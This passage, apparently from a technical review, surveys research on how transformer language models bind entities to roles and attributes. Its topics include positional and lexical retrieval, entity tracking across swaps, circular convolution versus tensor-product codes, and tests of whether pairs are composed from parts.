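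They also blocked attention between particular tokens in gemma-2-2b-it. When the answer came before the earlier occurrence of the question's word, they stopped the word in the question from attending to that occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came after the earlier occurrence, accuracy was still 90% even with the word in the question blocked from attending to any of the listed items in every layer. This fits the account well, because reflexive retrieval, used in the first case, has to collect a pointer first, whereas lexical retrieval, used in the second, needs only the word itself.

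### Why position fails in the middle of a list

With 20 groups, the positional signal almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups, so a signal pointing to the sixth group might produce the item from the fifth or seventh.

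The likely reason is that the order codes of neighbouring groups are too similar. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify a group's place from its vectors. The first and last groups were easy to identify, but the vectors of the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list. A query for "eleventh" will then also match the keys for "tenth" and "twelfth". Lexical and reflexive addresses don't have this problem, since the name "Pete" is no more similar to neighbouring names than to any others. The model relies more on these addresses in the middle of the list.

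The researchers summarised this in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) × [i = l] + w_ref(r) × [i = r].

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ(p) depends on p's place in the list. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each support a single group. The researchers fitted the weights to gemma-2-2b-it's answers and compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities for other combinations of p, l and r. A similarity of 1 means perfect agreement.

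| Prediction | Answer is first in its group | Answer is second | Answer is third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

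Exact position alone predicts the model's choices worse than treating every group as equally likely. But the researchers had forced the signals to disagree, so this doesn't mean that the model would make as many mistakes on ordinary text. When they made the positional signal agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently chose the item that both pointed to.

The pattern held in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the tasks, and two did all ten, which included music festivals, laboratory experiments and Python dictionaries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except in the first group. They suggest this may be why language models often overlook information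 in the middle of long texts.

### When the facts change

In the examples so far, the facts stay the same throughout the text. Suppose instead that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and that someone then swaps the contents of R and S. The model can't correct its record at "rabbit", because the vectors at earlier tokens never depend on later ones. It could write at a later token a new list of what each box contains. Or it could keep the old records, store the swap separately, and apply it when someone asks about a box.

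Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found evidence that models change which tag they look up instead of writing a new list. Box R and the rabbit have tag 0, and Box S and the sock have tag 1. When asked about Box R after the swap, the model changes the tag it looks up from 0 to 1 and finds the sock. The sock's tag never changes. In their experiments, information about the object reached the answer directly from the object's first mention, while information about the boxes took effect only after the sentence about the swap. If the model had written a new list, the information about the object should have passed through that list.

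Oh and Demberg then searched for the attention heads responsible. In Gemma-2 9B, 38 of 672 heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of heads of the same size. One group of these heads seems to determine where the model attends. When Oh and Demberg replaced these heads' attention pattern with the pattern from a prompt whose answer was in a different place, the score of the object at that place in the original prompt rose by 6.79. In a control, the other prompt had a different object in the same place, and that object's score rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore pass on a location rather than the object itself.

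Gemma and Llama seem to match the tags differently. Oh and Demberg changed the tag in the query at the final token, in the keys at the boxes and objects, or in both. If attention works by matching the two, either change alone should redirect it to the wrong box, and both together should cancel out. The table shows how far attention moved towards the other box, on a logarithmic scale:

| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random change |
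|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The smaller Gemma model behaves exactly as matching predicts. In the Llama models, changing the keys has a clear effect, but changing the query does little, and the two changes don't cancel. The effects in the larger Gemma model are weak, so these results don't establish a general difference between the two families. An attention score always depends on both a query and a key, so the Llama queries must contain something that the keys match. The method looks for a simple average difference between tags, and Oh and Demberg acknowledge that it could miss information in another form.

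Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used longer texts with seven boxes, in which objects are put in, removed and moved. They trained linear probes on the vector at the last token before the answer. For objects mentioned in the text, probes trained to identify which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. Accuracy was nearly 90%, where chance is 50%, for probes trained only to detect whether an object was in the box the question asked about. The vector seems to hold the contents of that one box but not a complete list. Tang and colleagues also found no sign that the model processes the changes one after another from layer to layer. It seems to gather all the relevant information at once when the question comes.

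This way of tracking changes can fail. When a text says that someone removes an object, CodeLlama-13B adds a "removed" tag to the object's vector, which makes the model less likely to name the object for any box. Suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the text says, "Remove the hat from Box 0". The hat should still be in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1 70B in 49%. Erasing the tag in a single layer restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama-13B's failures and 59% of Llama-3.1 70B's.

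CodeLlama-13B did record which box the object came from. A probe could read this at the box number's token, even more accurately than at the object's. But erasing the information from the box number's token did not change whether the model named the removed object. The model had the right binding but did not use it, so an auditor relying on the probe would have expected the model to answer correctly.

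Wu and colleagues trained a transformer that resolves variables as it reads, so the architecture doesn't require waiting for the question. They trained it only to follow chains. Tang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have less need to keep a running list, because the sentences that describe changes name the objects involved.

### What the full stop stores

McCoy and colleagues found that a decoder can rebuild a sentence from the vector at its full stop, which seems to conflict with the idea that items stay at their own positions. Oh and Demberg replaced the vector at the full stop after the sentence about the swap, then asked about each of the three boxes. This had a limited effect, mostly on one box, whereas replacing the vector at the final colon had a stronger effect for all three. Tang and colleagues found that probes on the full stop after the last change did worse than probes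 at the end of the question.

But a record of a sentence is different from a record of the situation. "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" doesn't mention the rabbit or the sock, so a full stop could store every word of that sentence, in the right roles, without storing what any box now contains. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model.

The experiments also measure different things. The decoders show what information the full stop contains, while replacing its vector shows whether the model uses that information for a particular answer. When the answer is a single item from the text, the model seems to fetch it from the item's own position, as the sock and drinks examples show. To rework a whole sentence, the model probably draws on many positions, as the edits to GPT-OSS-20b suggested.

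The two accounts mostly describe different places in the network. The tokens for individual items hold small records of single facts, the full stop holds a record of its sentence, and the end of a question holds what the model needs to answer it. The accounts would conflict only if one of them were taken to cover all binding. Transformers can combine several pairs in one vector, as they do at the full stop, but the results with boxes are evidence against one vector holding the current state of everything in the text.

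## The view that transformers compute like circular-convolution systems

A transformer adds vectors in its residual stream and finds items by comparing vectors. All vector symbolic architectures, the family of systems that includes circular convolution, do the same, and some researchers conclude that transformers compute in much the same way. But the resemblance is little evidence for circular convolution in particular, because the whole family shares it.

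### Analogies and measurements

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) makes the broadest case for this view. In this account, a key acts as a role, the value at the same position acts as its filler, and a query is a cue for the role whose filler the model needs. The attention weights perform a soft version of unbinding, and the residual stream sums the results. If the keys overlap too much, the model should confuse its variables, just as a vector symbolic architecture does when its roles are too similar.

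This account is an analogy, and Dhayalkar calls the correspondence approximate. The article proposes measurements, such as fitting circular convolution to what an attention head does, but reports no experiments. The analogy is weakest for binding itself, because ordinary attention never multiplies a key by a value. A key and a value are paired only because they come from the same token position. This is address-based binding, so most of the evidence that would support Dhayalkar's account would support the address view equally well.

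Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, measured the smallest version of GPT-2 and found that its word vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, as are the vectors that make up its attention matrices. Vector symbolic architectures need this property, but it is weak evidence that GPT-2 is one. Random vectors of the same width, 768 entries, are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04.

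They also tried to rebuild the input weights of individual neurons as plain sums of word vectors and, in some cases, attention outputs. For more than 80% of neurons in the first layer, the sum had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the real weights. One neuron's sum contained many first names, such as Chris and Kevin, and another's contained "remarked", "commented" and "complained". In the middle layers, where the sums could also include vectors written by earlier layers, 30 to 50% of neurons reached a cosine similarity of 0.3.

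These cosines are hard to interpret without a control. GPT-2 has about 50,000 word vectors. By a rough calculation, if you add up the 40 best matches for a random 768-dimensional vector among 50,000 other random vectors, the sum has a cosine of about 0.6 with the original. This is not an exact baseline, because Knittel and colleagues searched more restrictively and real word vectors aren't random. The coherent word lists are better evidence, since chance would not produce them. A small intervention is also better evidence: silencing one neuron lowered the score of "to" after "In relation" but not after "I was listening".

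The measurements suggest that GPT-2 writes and reads sums of vectors, but the claim about binding remains an analogy. Knittel and colleagues interpret the attention matrices as binding operations, so that Mc₁ + c₂ marks c₁ as the first of two concepts. They didn't test whether the model uses these matrices to keep two items apart. Wattenberg and Viégas draw the same parallel but warn that the matrices may not differ enough from one another or from the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

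Binding by matrix is also much more general than circular convolution. Convolving with a fixed role is the same as multiplying by a matrix in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. A transformer's matrices don't have to follow this pattern, and the GPT-2 study did not test for it.

### Why adding phases is circular convolution

The more specific case for circular convolution rests on the Fourier transform, which makes the operation much simpler. Entry m of the transform of a vector x with n entries is

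F(x)[m] = the sum over j of x[j] × ω^(mj), where ω = e^(−2πi/n).

Entry j of f ⊛ r is the sum over k of f[j − k] × r[k]. Substituting this for x[j] and splitting ω^(mj) into ω^(mk) × ω^(m(j−k)) gives

F(f ⊛ r)[m] = (sum over k of r[k] × ω^(mk)) × (sum over j of f[j − k] × ω^(m(j−k))) = F(r)[m] × F(f)[m].

The wrap-around makes no difference because ωⁿ = 1. One can therefore convolve two vectors by multiplying their transforms entry by entry and transforming the result back.

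Each entry of a transform is a complex number, which has a length and an angle, called its phase. Multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their lengths and adds their phases. If every length is one, as in the unitary vectors that Plate described, only the phases change. Some systems therefore store their vectors as phases from the start. *Robust Reasoning and Learning with Brain-Inspired Representations under Hardware-Induced Nonlinearities* (2026) explains that binding in these systems means adding the phases.

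In the two-entry example, the transform of (x₀, x₁) is (x₀ + x₁, x₀ − x₁). Alice and agent, both (1, 0), become (1, 1), with phases of 0° and 0°. Bob and patient, both (0, 1), become (1, −1), with phases of 0° and 180°. Adding the phases of Bob and patient gives 0° and 360°, and 360° is the same as 0°. This is why "Bob as patient" had the same code as "Alice as agent".

### Rotary position encoding

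Many current language models mark positions with rotary encoding, which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. Rotating a pair (x, y) adds to the phase of the complex number x + iy, so rotating a key binds it to a position by exactly the operation just described.

The position vectors also follow a known method. *Real-Valued Hyperdimensional Sequence Representations with Hadamard Product Binding and Shift Equivariance* (2026) describes fractional power encoding, which makes the vector for position t by binding a base vector to itself t times. Rotary encoding likewise adds the same angle for each additional token.

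Suppose one pair turns by 30° per token. A key of (1, 0) at position 3 turns by 90°, and a query of (1, 0) at position 5 turns by 150°. Their inner product is the cosine of the difference, cos 60° = 0.5. It would also be 0.5 at positions 103 and 105, so attention depends on the distance between tokens.

The algebra matches exactly, but designers build rotary encoding into the model, and it binds content only to token positions, not to roles such as agent. The rotated keys also stay separate, so the model never has to recover one from a sum. McCoy and colleagues point out that rotary encoding changes only the queries and keys and adds no position vectors to the residual stream. GPT-OSS-20b uses this encoding, so the roles they edited in its residual stream must have emerged in training, and rotary encoding doesn't explain what form those roles take.

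### Networks that learn modular addition

Ordinary training produces phase addition in at least one task, modular addition. This is arithmetic on a clock, so with twelve hours, 9 + 5 = 2. If each number is written as a vector with a 1 in that number's position and 0s elsewhere, the circular convolution of the vectors for 9 and 5 is the vector for 2, so modular addition is circular convolution of these vectors.

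In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. It represents each number by sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies and combines them using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

which adds the phases. Gradient descent can therefore find something close to circular convolution when a task calls for it.

Binding Alice to a role differs from adding numbers because a binding code has to keep different pairs distinct. A network that adds numbers can discard which ones it added, since 9 + 5 and 8 + 6 should give the same answer. Even for modular addition, training doesn't always lead to the same method. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes to a network's settings could make it learn a different procedure, which starts by averaging the two numbers' vectors.

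### Linear attention is a tensor product

Another correspondence is exact but supports a different scheme. Ordinary attention turns the inner products of a query with the keys into weights by taking exponentials and rescaling. Linear attention, in its simplest form, uses the inner products themselves as weights. For a query q, keys k₁, k₂, … and values v₁, v₂, …, the output is

(k₁ · q) v₁ + (k₂ · q) v₂ + … = (v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + …) q.

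The sum in brackets is Smolensky's tensor product code, with the values as fillers and the keys as roles, and multiplying it by q is his unbinding step. If the keys are the vectors for agent and patient and the values are the vectors for Alice and Bob, the sum is the same two-by-two matrix as in the hand calculation. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber described this connection in 2021, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that it may help explain how transformers produce and read tensor product codes.

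Linear attention has the advantage of a fixed-size memory. With keys and values of length 128, the matrix has 16,384 entries however long the text is. But, as in any tensor product code, similar keys interfere. If a query has inner products of 4 and 2 with two keys, linear attention weights their values two to one, whereas the exponentials in ordinary attention weight them about seven to one. Ordinary attention avoids much of this interference by keeping every key and value separately, so it never forms the matrix. Since the matrix is an uncompressed tensor product, even a model with linear attention isn't using circular convolution in this step.

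### Networks built to use holographic codes

Some networks do use circular convolution or a close relative because their designers built it in. *Holographic Global Convolutional Networks for Long-Range Prediction Tasks in Malware Detection* (2024) describes networks that bind and unbind features this way to detect malware. *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (2024) replaces a transformer's attention mechanism with one based on binding, and reports better language modelling results than a standard transformer achieves. Its binding operation lies between phase addition and the tensor product.

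These networks show that such operations can be useful, but not that an ordinary transformer learns them. The operations may even need a step that a standard transformer lacks. In *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021), unbinding divides by each entry of the role's Fourier transform, which magnifies errors when an entry is close to zero. The paper adds a projection step to deal with such numerical problems.

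*Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) decodes language models' representations into a vector symbolic architecture. In this kind of method, the researcher chooses the target code, so successful decoding doesn't show that the model itself uses that code.

### Direct tests of circular convolution

A direct test would fit circular convolution and rival operations to the activations of an ordinary trained network and compare the results. Published tests of this kind on language models are hard to find. McCoy and colleagues ran one in 2018 on a much simpler network, a recurrent one that reverses lists of digits. They replaced the tensor product in their fitting method with circular convolution or with entry-by-entry multiplication, and measured how often the decoder still gave the right output:

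| Binding operation | Vector length | Right-to-left roles | Bidirectional roles | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | 20 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 24,000 |
| Circular convolution | 20 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 1,500 |
| Circular convolution | 60 | 0.964 | 0.066 | 4,600 |
| Entry-by-entry product | 20 | 0.617 | 0.386 | 1,500 |
| Entry-by-entry product | 60 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 4,600 |

Circular convolution of length 60 fits well with right-to-left roles, but this is no evidence that the network uses it, because convolution of that length can reproduce any code that gives each digit-position pair a fixed vector. Ten digits and six positions make 60 pairs. Suppose each digit's vector has a single 1 in a different one of places 0 to 9, and each position's vector has a single 1 in a different one of places 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Convolving the two gives a vector with a single 1, in a different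 place for each pair, and the final linear layer can map each of these vectors to any other vector.

The failure with bidirectional roles isn't evidence against circular convolution either. Bidirectional roles can imitate right-to-left roles, so a good solution existed, but the fitting program did not find it. McCoy and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and conclude only that the two alternatives show promise but seem to need longer vectors.

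Evidence from models that handle images is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a 2022 study that searched for such binding mechanisms in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared vector space, with largely negative results. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained about 500 small transformers of a similar design on artificial scenes with up to two objects. They tried to predict each scene's vector from the objects' features, using either a plain sum or a sum plus entry-by-entry products.

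For objects absent from the training data, the plain sum did not capture which features belonged together, and the products largely fixed this. The product formula also fitted best in the networks that performed best on new objects. When Uselis and colleagues applied it to CLIP, it recovered the individual features but almost never how they were paired.

This is good evidence that networks can learn a compact code based on multiplication, but the researchers did not compare that code with circular convolution. The formula that worked best multiplies the features of both objects together, whereas Plate's scheme binds each pair separately and adds the results, so the network may have learned a different kind of code.

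### Why a learned compression could take another form

The size of tensor products is the reason to expect some compression. Even if fillers and roles had only 64 entries each, a single tensor product would fill a residual stream of 4,096 entries, which the model also needs for everything else it represents. *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015) presents circular convolution as a response to this problem.

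But circular convolution is just one way to compress a tensor product. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) mentions a general form called quadratic binding, which includes both operations. In quadratic binding, each entry of the result can be a weighted sum of all the products of a filler entry and a role entry. For vectors of length 100, that makes a million weights, and circular convolution sets each of them to 0 or 1 in a fixed pattern. The pattern suits Plate's purpose of binding arbitrary random vectors without any training. A trained network can instead adapt the weights to the pairs in its training data.

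Such a network can distinguish more sentences with the same amount of space. In the two-person example, circular convolution gave "Alice distrusts herself" and "Bob distrusts himself" the same code, (1, 1). Suppose the network instead keeps Alice's two cells of the tensor product and drops Bob's. The codes are (1, 0) for "Alice distrusts Bob", (0, 1) for "Bob distrusts Alice", (1, 1) for "Alice distrusts herself" and (0, 0) for "Bob distrusts himself". All four codes differ because, with only two people, Bob must fill any role that Alice doesn't. With a third person, this compression would fail, and training would have to find another.

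## Whether pairs are composed from parts or stored whole

Tensor products and circular convolution both build a pair from reusable parts, such as one vector for Alice and one for the role of agent. A network could instead learn atomic pair features, with an unrelated direction for each pair. Both methods distinguish "Alice distrusts Bob" from "Bob distrusts Alice", so a model that can tell the two sentences apart could be using either.

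Finding a direction for Alice doesn't show whether pairs are composed from parts or stored whole either. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) considers a network with one neuron for each combination of a colour and a shape. It has no neuron for red, yet a linear probe can detect red by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. Pairs composed from parts could also be mistaken for pairs stored whole. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that if a network marks a role by multiplying the filler by a matrix, a search for features may return what look like separate directions for the same filler in different roles.

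### The counting argument

The number of possible pairs is one reason to doubt that language models store pairs whole. A language with 50,000 words and 20 roles has a million possible pairs of a word and a role, but only 50,020 parts. With the 3,771 roles that best fitted GPT-OSS-20b on Python programs, 50,000 words would give almost 190 million pairs. If each pair had its own direction of a thousand numbers, the table of directions would be about nine times the size of the whole model. However, most of these pairs would never occur, and a model needs to store only those that do.

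The main obstacle to storing every pair whole is that the network has to learn each one separately. It must learn "hedgehog as object" from sentences in which a hedgehog is the object, however often hedgehogs appear as subjects in its training data. Space in the residual stream is a smaller obstacle, because superposition lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. In the extreme case, Olah explains, four on-off neurons can represent 16 coloured shapes, just as four bits can represent 16 numbers, although reading such a dense code generally takes a nonlinear step.

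The argument is much weaker when only a few pairs matter. In addition, for example, the final digits of two numbers can combine in only 100 ways. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. An auditor may also be interested in only a few pairs. Three possible holders of a goal (the model, the user and a character in the text) and ten kinds of goal make 30 pairs, which a model could easily store whole.

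Storing pairs whole can also be useful. With one neuron per pair, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles, by adding the outputs of the neurons for the first two pairs. No weighted sum of separate colour and shape neurons can do this.

### Predicting a pair from its parts

If a network builds its pairs from parts, we should be able to predict some pairs from others. Suppose each person's vector has two entries, and the codes for three people as patients are (3, 1) for Alice, (0, 2) for Bob and (3, 3) for Carol. Carol's code is the sum of the other two. In a tensor-product code, the same must hold for agents. If Alice as agent is (1, −1) and Bob as agent is (4, 0), then Carol as agent must be (5, −1). With atomic pair features, Carol's agent code could be any vector.

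McCoy and colleagues used this idea to test the networks to which they had fitted tensor products with DISCOVER. They left certain pairs out of the data used to fit the formula, then checked whether it could still produce working vectors for inputs containing those pairs. They had not withheld these pairs when training the networks. The test therefore shows whether a network's existing vectors share parts, but not how the network would handle a pair absent from its training data.

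| Material | Pairs left out of the fit |
|---|---|
| Lists of letters | A in first place, B in second, and so on up to F in sixth |
| Lists of five nouns | 20 nouns for each place |
| Sentences with two clauses | 10 nouns for each of four noun positions |
| Arithmetic | 1, 2 and 3 as the first number, 4, 5 and 6 as the second, 7, 8 and 9 as the third |
| Syllogisms | 10 nouns for each noun position |
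| Python programs | 4 letters for each of six places in the lists |
| Passives and questions | 10 nouns for each of six noun positions |

Most of these experiments used inputs with a fixed layout. In more varied sentences, "doctor" might appear in a prepositional phrase where subjects often appear, even if it is never the subject. If the network's code depended partly on word order, the fit could still capture some information about "doctor as subject". For the same reason, the researchers counted each letter's position from both ends of the list.

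### Why chance is 1/n!

A fit with no information about the new pairs can still get some answers right by elimination. In the list A M C D Q W, for example, suppose that A, C and D are in positions where they never appeared in the data used for the fit. The other three pairs are familiar, so the fit places M, Q and W correctly. The remaining three letters can fill the three gaps in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a random choice is right one time in six. With n new pairs the chance is 1/n!, which is 50% for two pairs, 17% for three, 4% for four and 0.8% for five. With a single new pair the chance is 100%, because only one gap remains. Only inputs with two or more new pairs therefore provide evidence about the code.

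This baseline is demanding because it assumes that the fit can recover which letters are present even when it can't recover their positions. Picking a random letter for each gap would almost never succeed.

### What happened with the new pairs

In 11 of the 12 combinations of network and letter-list task, average accuracy was well above the baseline for the larger numbers of new pairs, although in some cases it varied a lot between runs. The exception was the standard transformer on the interleaving task.

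All seven language models also passed the test on their full-stop vectors, for both lists and sentences. The only failures were in the first layer, where accuracy was sometimes no better than the baseline. That makes sense if the full-stop vector does not yet contain much information about the preceding words.

GPT-OSS-20b passed on five of its six tasks and failed on arithmetic. On the inputs that the researchers used to tune the method, accuracy with two new pairs was 43% for arithmetic (below the 50% baseline), 94% for syllogisms and 100% for each of the other four tasks.

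Arithmetic has very few possible pairs, so the model might well store them whole. But the failure could also come from the test. With 1, 2 and 3 left out, the fit uses only seven different digits in first place. If the vectors for the ten digits differ in more than seven independent ways, seven examples may not determine how the role transforms the other three, even in a network that composes every pair. McCoy and colleagues treat failures as inconclusive, since noise could also cause them.

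### Networks whose code is known

To check the reasoning, the researchers built two networks that copy lists. In one, the encoder computed a tensor-product code from random filler and role vectors. In the other, the encoder had an independent random vector for every filler-role pair and added up the vectors for the pairs in the list. The researchers trained only the decoders, because training the encoders might have pushed the separate vectors into a regular pattern. Both networks copied lists with more than 99% accuracy.

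DISCOVER fitted both networks well on familiar pairs, which confirms that a close fit alone is no evidence that a network composes pairs from parts. On new pairs, it still worked for the tensor-product network but failed completely for the other network.

The method's success also depended on a penalty that McCoy and colleagues added to keep the formula from giving each pair its own code. The penalty pushes entries towards zero across the whole vocabulary, which in effect shortens the filler and role vectors. On full-stop vectors with five new pairs, accuracy in the three language models they used for tuning was 0% without the penalty and 86 to 90% with it. The same procedure found no compositional structure in the network with separate vectors, which suggests that the penalty does not create the structure.

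The standard transformer's failure on interleaving may be a side effect of how the researchers tuned the penalty. They chose its strength using B and E, but the transformer already scored perfectly on those letters without a penalty, so they applied none to it for the test with A, C, D and F.

Zhang and McCoy ran a similar experiment on recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers. They left out one number for each place, and the decoders then gave the right output for 94% of lists with at least one new pair. This is weak evidence by the 1/n! standard, because if the lists were otherwise random, about 88% of these lists contained exactly one new pair, and elimination alone could have reached about 94% overall. The match between the fitted and real vectors is more informative. The share of variance that the fit explained fell only from 95% to 93%, whereas losing one of the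 six pairs entirely would have lowered it by roughly a sixth.

### Composed vectors from a lookup table

The results with new pairs are good evidence that most of these networks' vectors have shared parts. The vectors could also have features specific to particular pairs, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. The results also don't show that the networks assemble each pair from its parts as they run.

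Vectors can be stored separately and still be predictable from one another, as in word2vec, an early method for representing words. Word2vec is a lookup table with an independent entry for each word. After training, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", at least according to a well-known result that later work has questioned. Someone who had the other three vectors could therefore predict "queen" fairly well. But if the training text had never contained "queen", the table would have had no useful entry for it. Networks that have well-structured codes but generalise badly may likewise lack useful codes for pairs that were missing from their training data.

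### Measuring whether a model uses roles

Whether a network develops reusable roles at all seems to depend heavily on its training data. Li and Webb studied this with transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2, which they trained from scratch to continue ABA and ABB patterns like those that Yang and colleagues gave to language models. Each input has just one complete example before the incomplete one, as in "lamp fish lamp, rope coin", where the answer is "rope". (The real inputs were arbitrary tokens.)

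The third token shows which pattern applies, so a model that represents roles should mark it as an A or a B. Li and Webb estimated this mark by averaging the vectors at the third token over 1,000 ABA inputs and 1,000 ABB inputs made from the same tokens. For a new ABA input, they then changed the vector z at the third token, in every layer, to

z − (average for ABA) + (average for ABB),

and did the reverse for ABB inputs. The flip rate is the share of inputs for which the model then gives exactly the answer that the other pattern requires. A high flip rate means that the model's answer depends on a mark for the role that works the same way for different tokens. A low one means that this average difference doesn't control the answer, though the model could still represent the role in a less uniform way.

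Four kinds of variety in the training data raised the flip rate:

| What varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Patterns, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The result for training examples is the least surprising, because models with very few examples memorised them and failed on new inputs. The comparison of two patterns with ten also changed the length of the patterns, from three tokens to five (such as ABCBA).

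### Right answers without roles

The experiment that tied tokens to one role is the most important for interpretation. In the extreme condition, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. A model could then learn each token's role without comparing the tokens in the example. As the number of tokens with a fixed role increased, the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero, even though accuracy on new inputs that kept to these assignments stayed near its ceiling.

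Li and Webb then reversed the assignments, so tokens that had always been A now appeared as B. Models from the extreme condition with a vocabulary of 100 tokens could no longer do the task. Models with larger vocabularies handled the reversal at every level of bias, even though the shortcut would have worked for them in training too. This fits the counting argument, since learning each token's role separately takes more effort as the vocabulary grows, while comparing tokens takes the same effort for any vocabulary.

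Li and Webb measured the flip rate in this experiment on the reversed inputs, but the near-perfect accuracy is for ordinary ones, so the low flip rate may partly reflect the models' general failure on unfamiliar inputs. That failure still shows that the models did not reach high accuracy on ordinary inputs by learning the general pattern.

Models can also change their method during training. With 50 or 100 tokens, they reached 95% accuracy while their flip rate was still close to zero, and the flip rate rose sharply only much later. For the 12-layer model with 50 tokens, this rise took about 6.5 times as many training steps as reaching high accuracy. A much smaller two-layer model had a flip rate of 96% by the time it could do the task. It seems to have lacked the capacity for the less general shortcut that the larger model learned first.

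### The same test on entities and attributes

In a second task, the input lists two entities with their attributes and then repeats one of the entities, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Li and Webb swapped the binding tags for the first and second pair at the last token and measured the flip rate, the share of answers that changed to the other entity's attribute. The flip rate was 100% when any token could be an entity or an attribute, and 44% when each token could be only one of the two. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with all larger vocabularies.

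The drop to 44% has a different interpretation from the one in the pattern task. The pairings changed with every input, so knowing that "Alice" is always an entity and "tall" always an attribute doesn't reveal whether Alice is tall. A model that reliably answers such questions has to bind in some way. The lower flip rate suggests that it relies less on tags that carry over between inputs, and perhaps more on a code tied to particular tokens.

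Ordinary language resembles the fixed-role condition, because names are rarely attributes and adjectives are rarely entities. But it also has a very large vocabulary, and in the pattern task a large vocabulary was enough to make models learn the general method. Li and Webb say it is unclear how these effects combine in large models trained for a long time on mixed data.

### Other architectures

Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that might help it handle roles. One version had separate weights for each position outside attention, and another used the same vector as query, key and value. Both had flip rates of 100% on the pattern task. A version that computed attention scores with a small network instead of an inner product averaged about 90%.

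A network without attention, like the one that learned to match entities with attributes, reached 100% on the pattern task in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. As with the transformer, its flip rate fell as more tokens had a fixed role, and with a small vocabulary it failed when the roles were reversed. On these tasks, the variety of the data mattered much more than the architecture.

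In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found something similar for images. The accuracy of vision models dropped by 27 to 95% on new combinations of familiar properties. More diverse data solved the problem, but more data of the same kind didn't. A model whose vectors had a linear structure could generalise perfectly from two combinations for each value of a property.

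### One model, different kinds of content

If training data determine whether a network learns reusable roles, a single model may learn them for some content but not for other content. The reversal curse may be an example. A language model that learned in training that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone often cannot name Mary Stone's husband. When a fact is in the prompt, models can usually name either member of a pair given the other, as they did with people and their favourite foods.

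Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that a transformer fails to connect the representation of Mary Stone that it forms in its lower layers, when it reads her as a subject, with the one it forms in its upper layers, when it predicts her as an object. If so, for facts stored in the weights, "Mary as subject" and "Mary as object" would be almost as separate as atomic pair features.

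Their experiments fit this explanation. Standard transformers learned to reverse facts when each person was represented by a single unique vector instead of a name made of several tokens. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98, on a scale where a model that always ranked the right answer first would score 1 and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5. With names, a model learned to reverse facts when it was trained to predict its own internal vector for a person instead of the words of the name. This worked less well the more people shared a first or last name, which suggests that the model also had trouble keeping different people apart.

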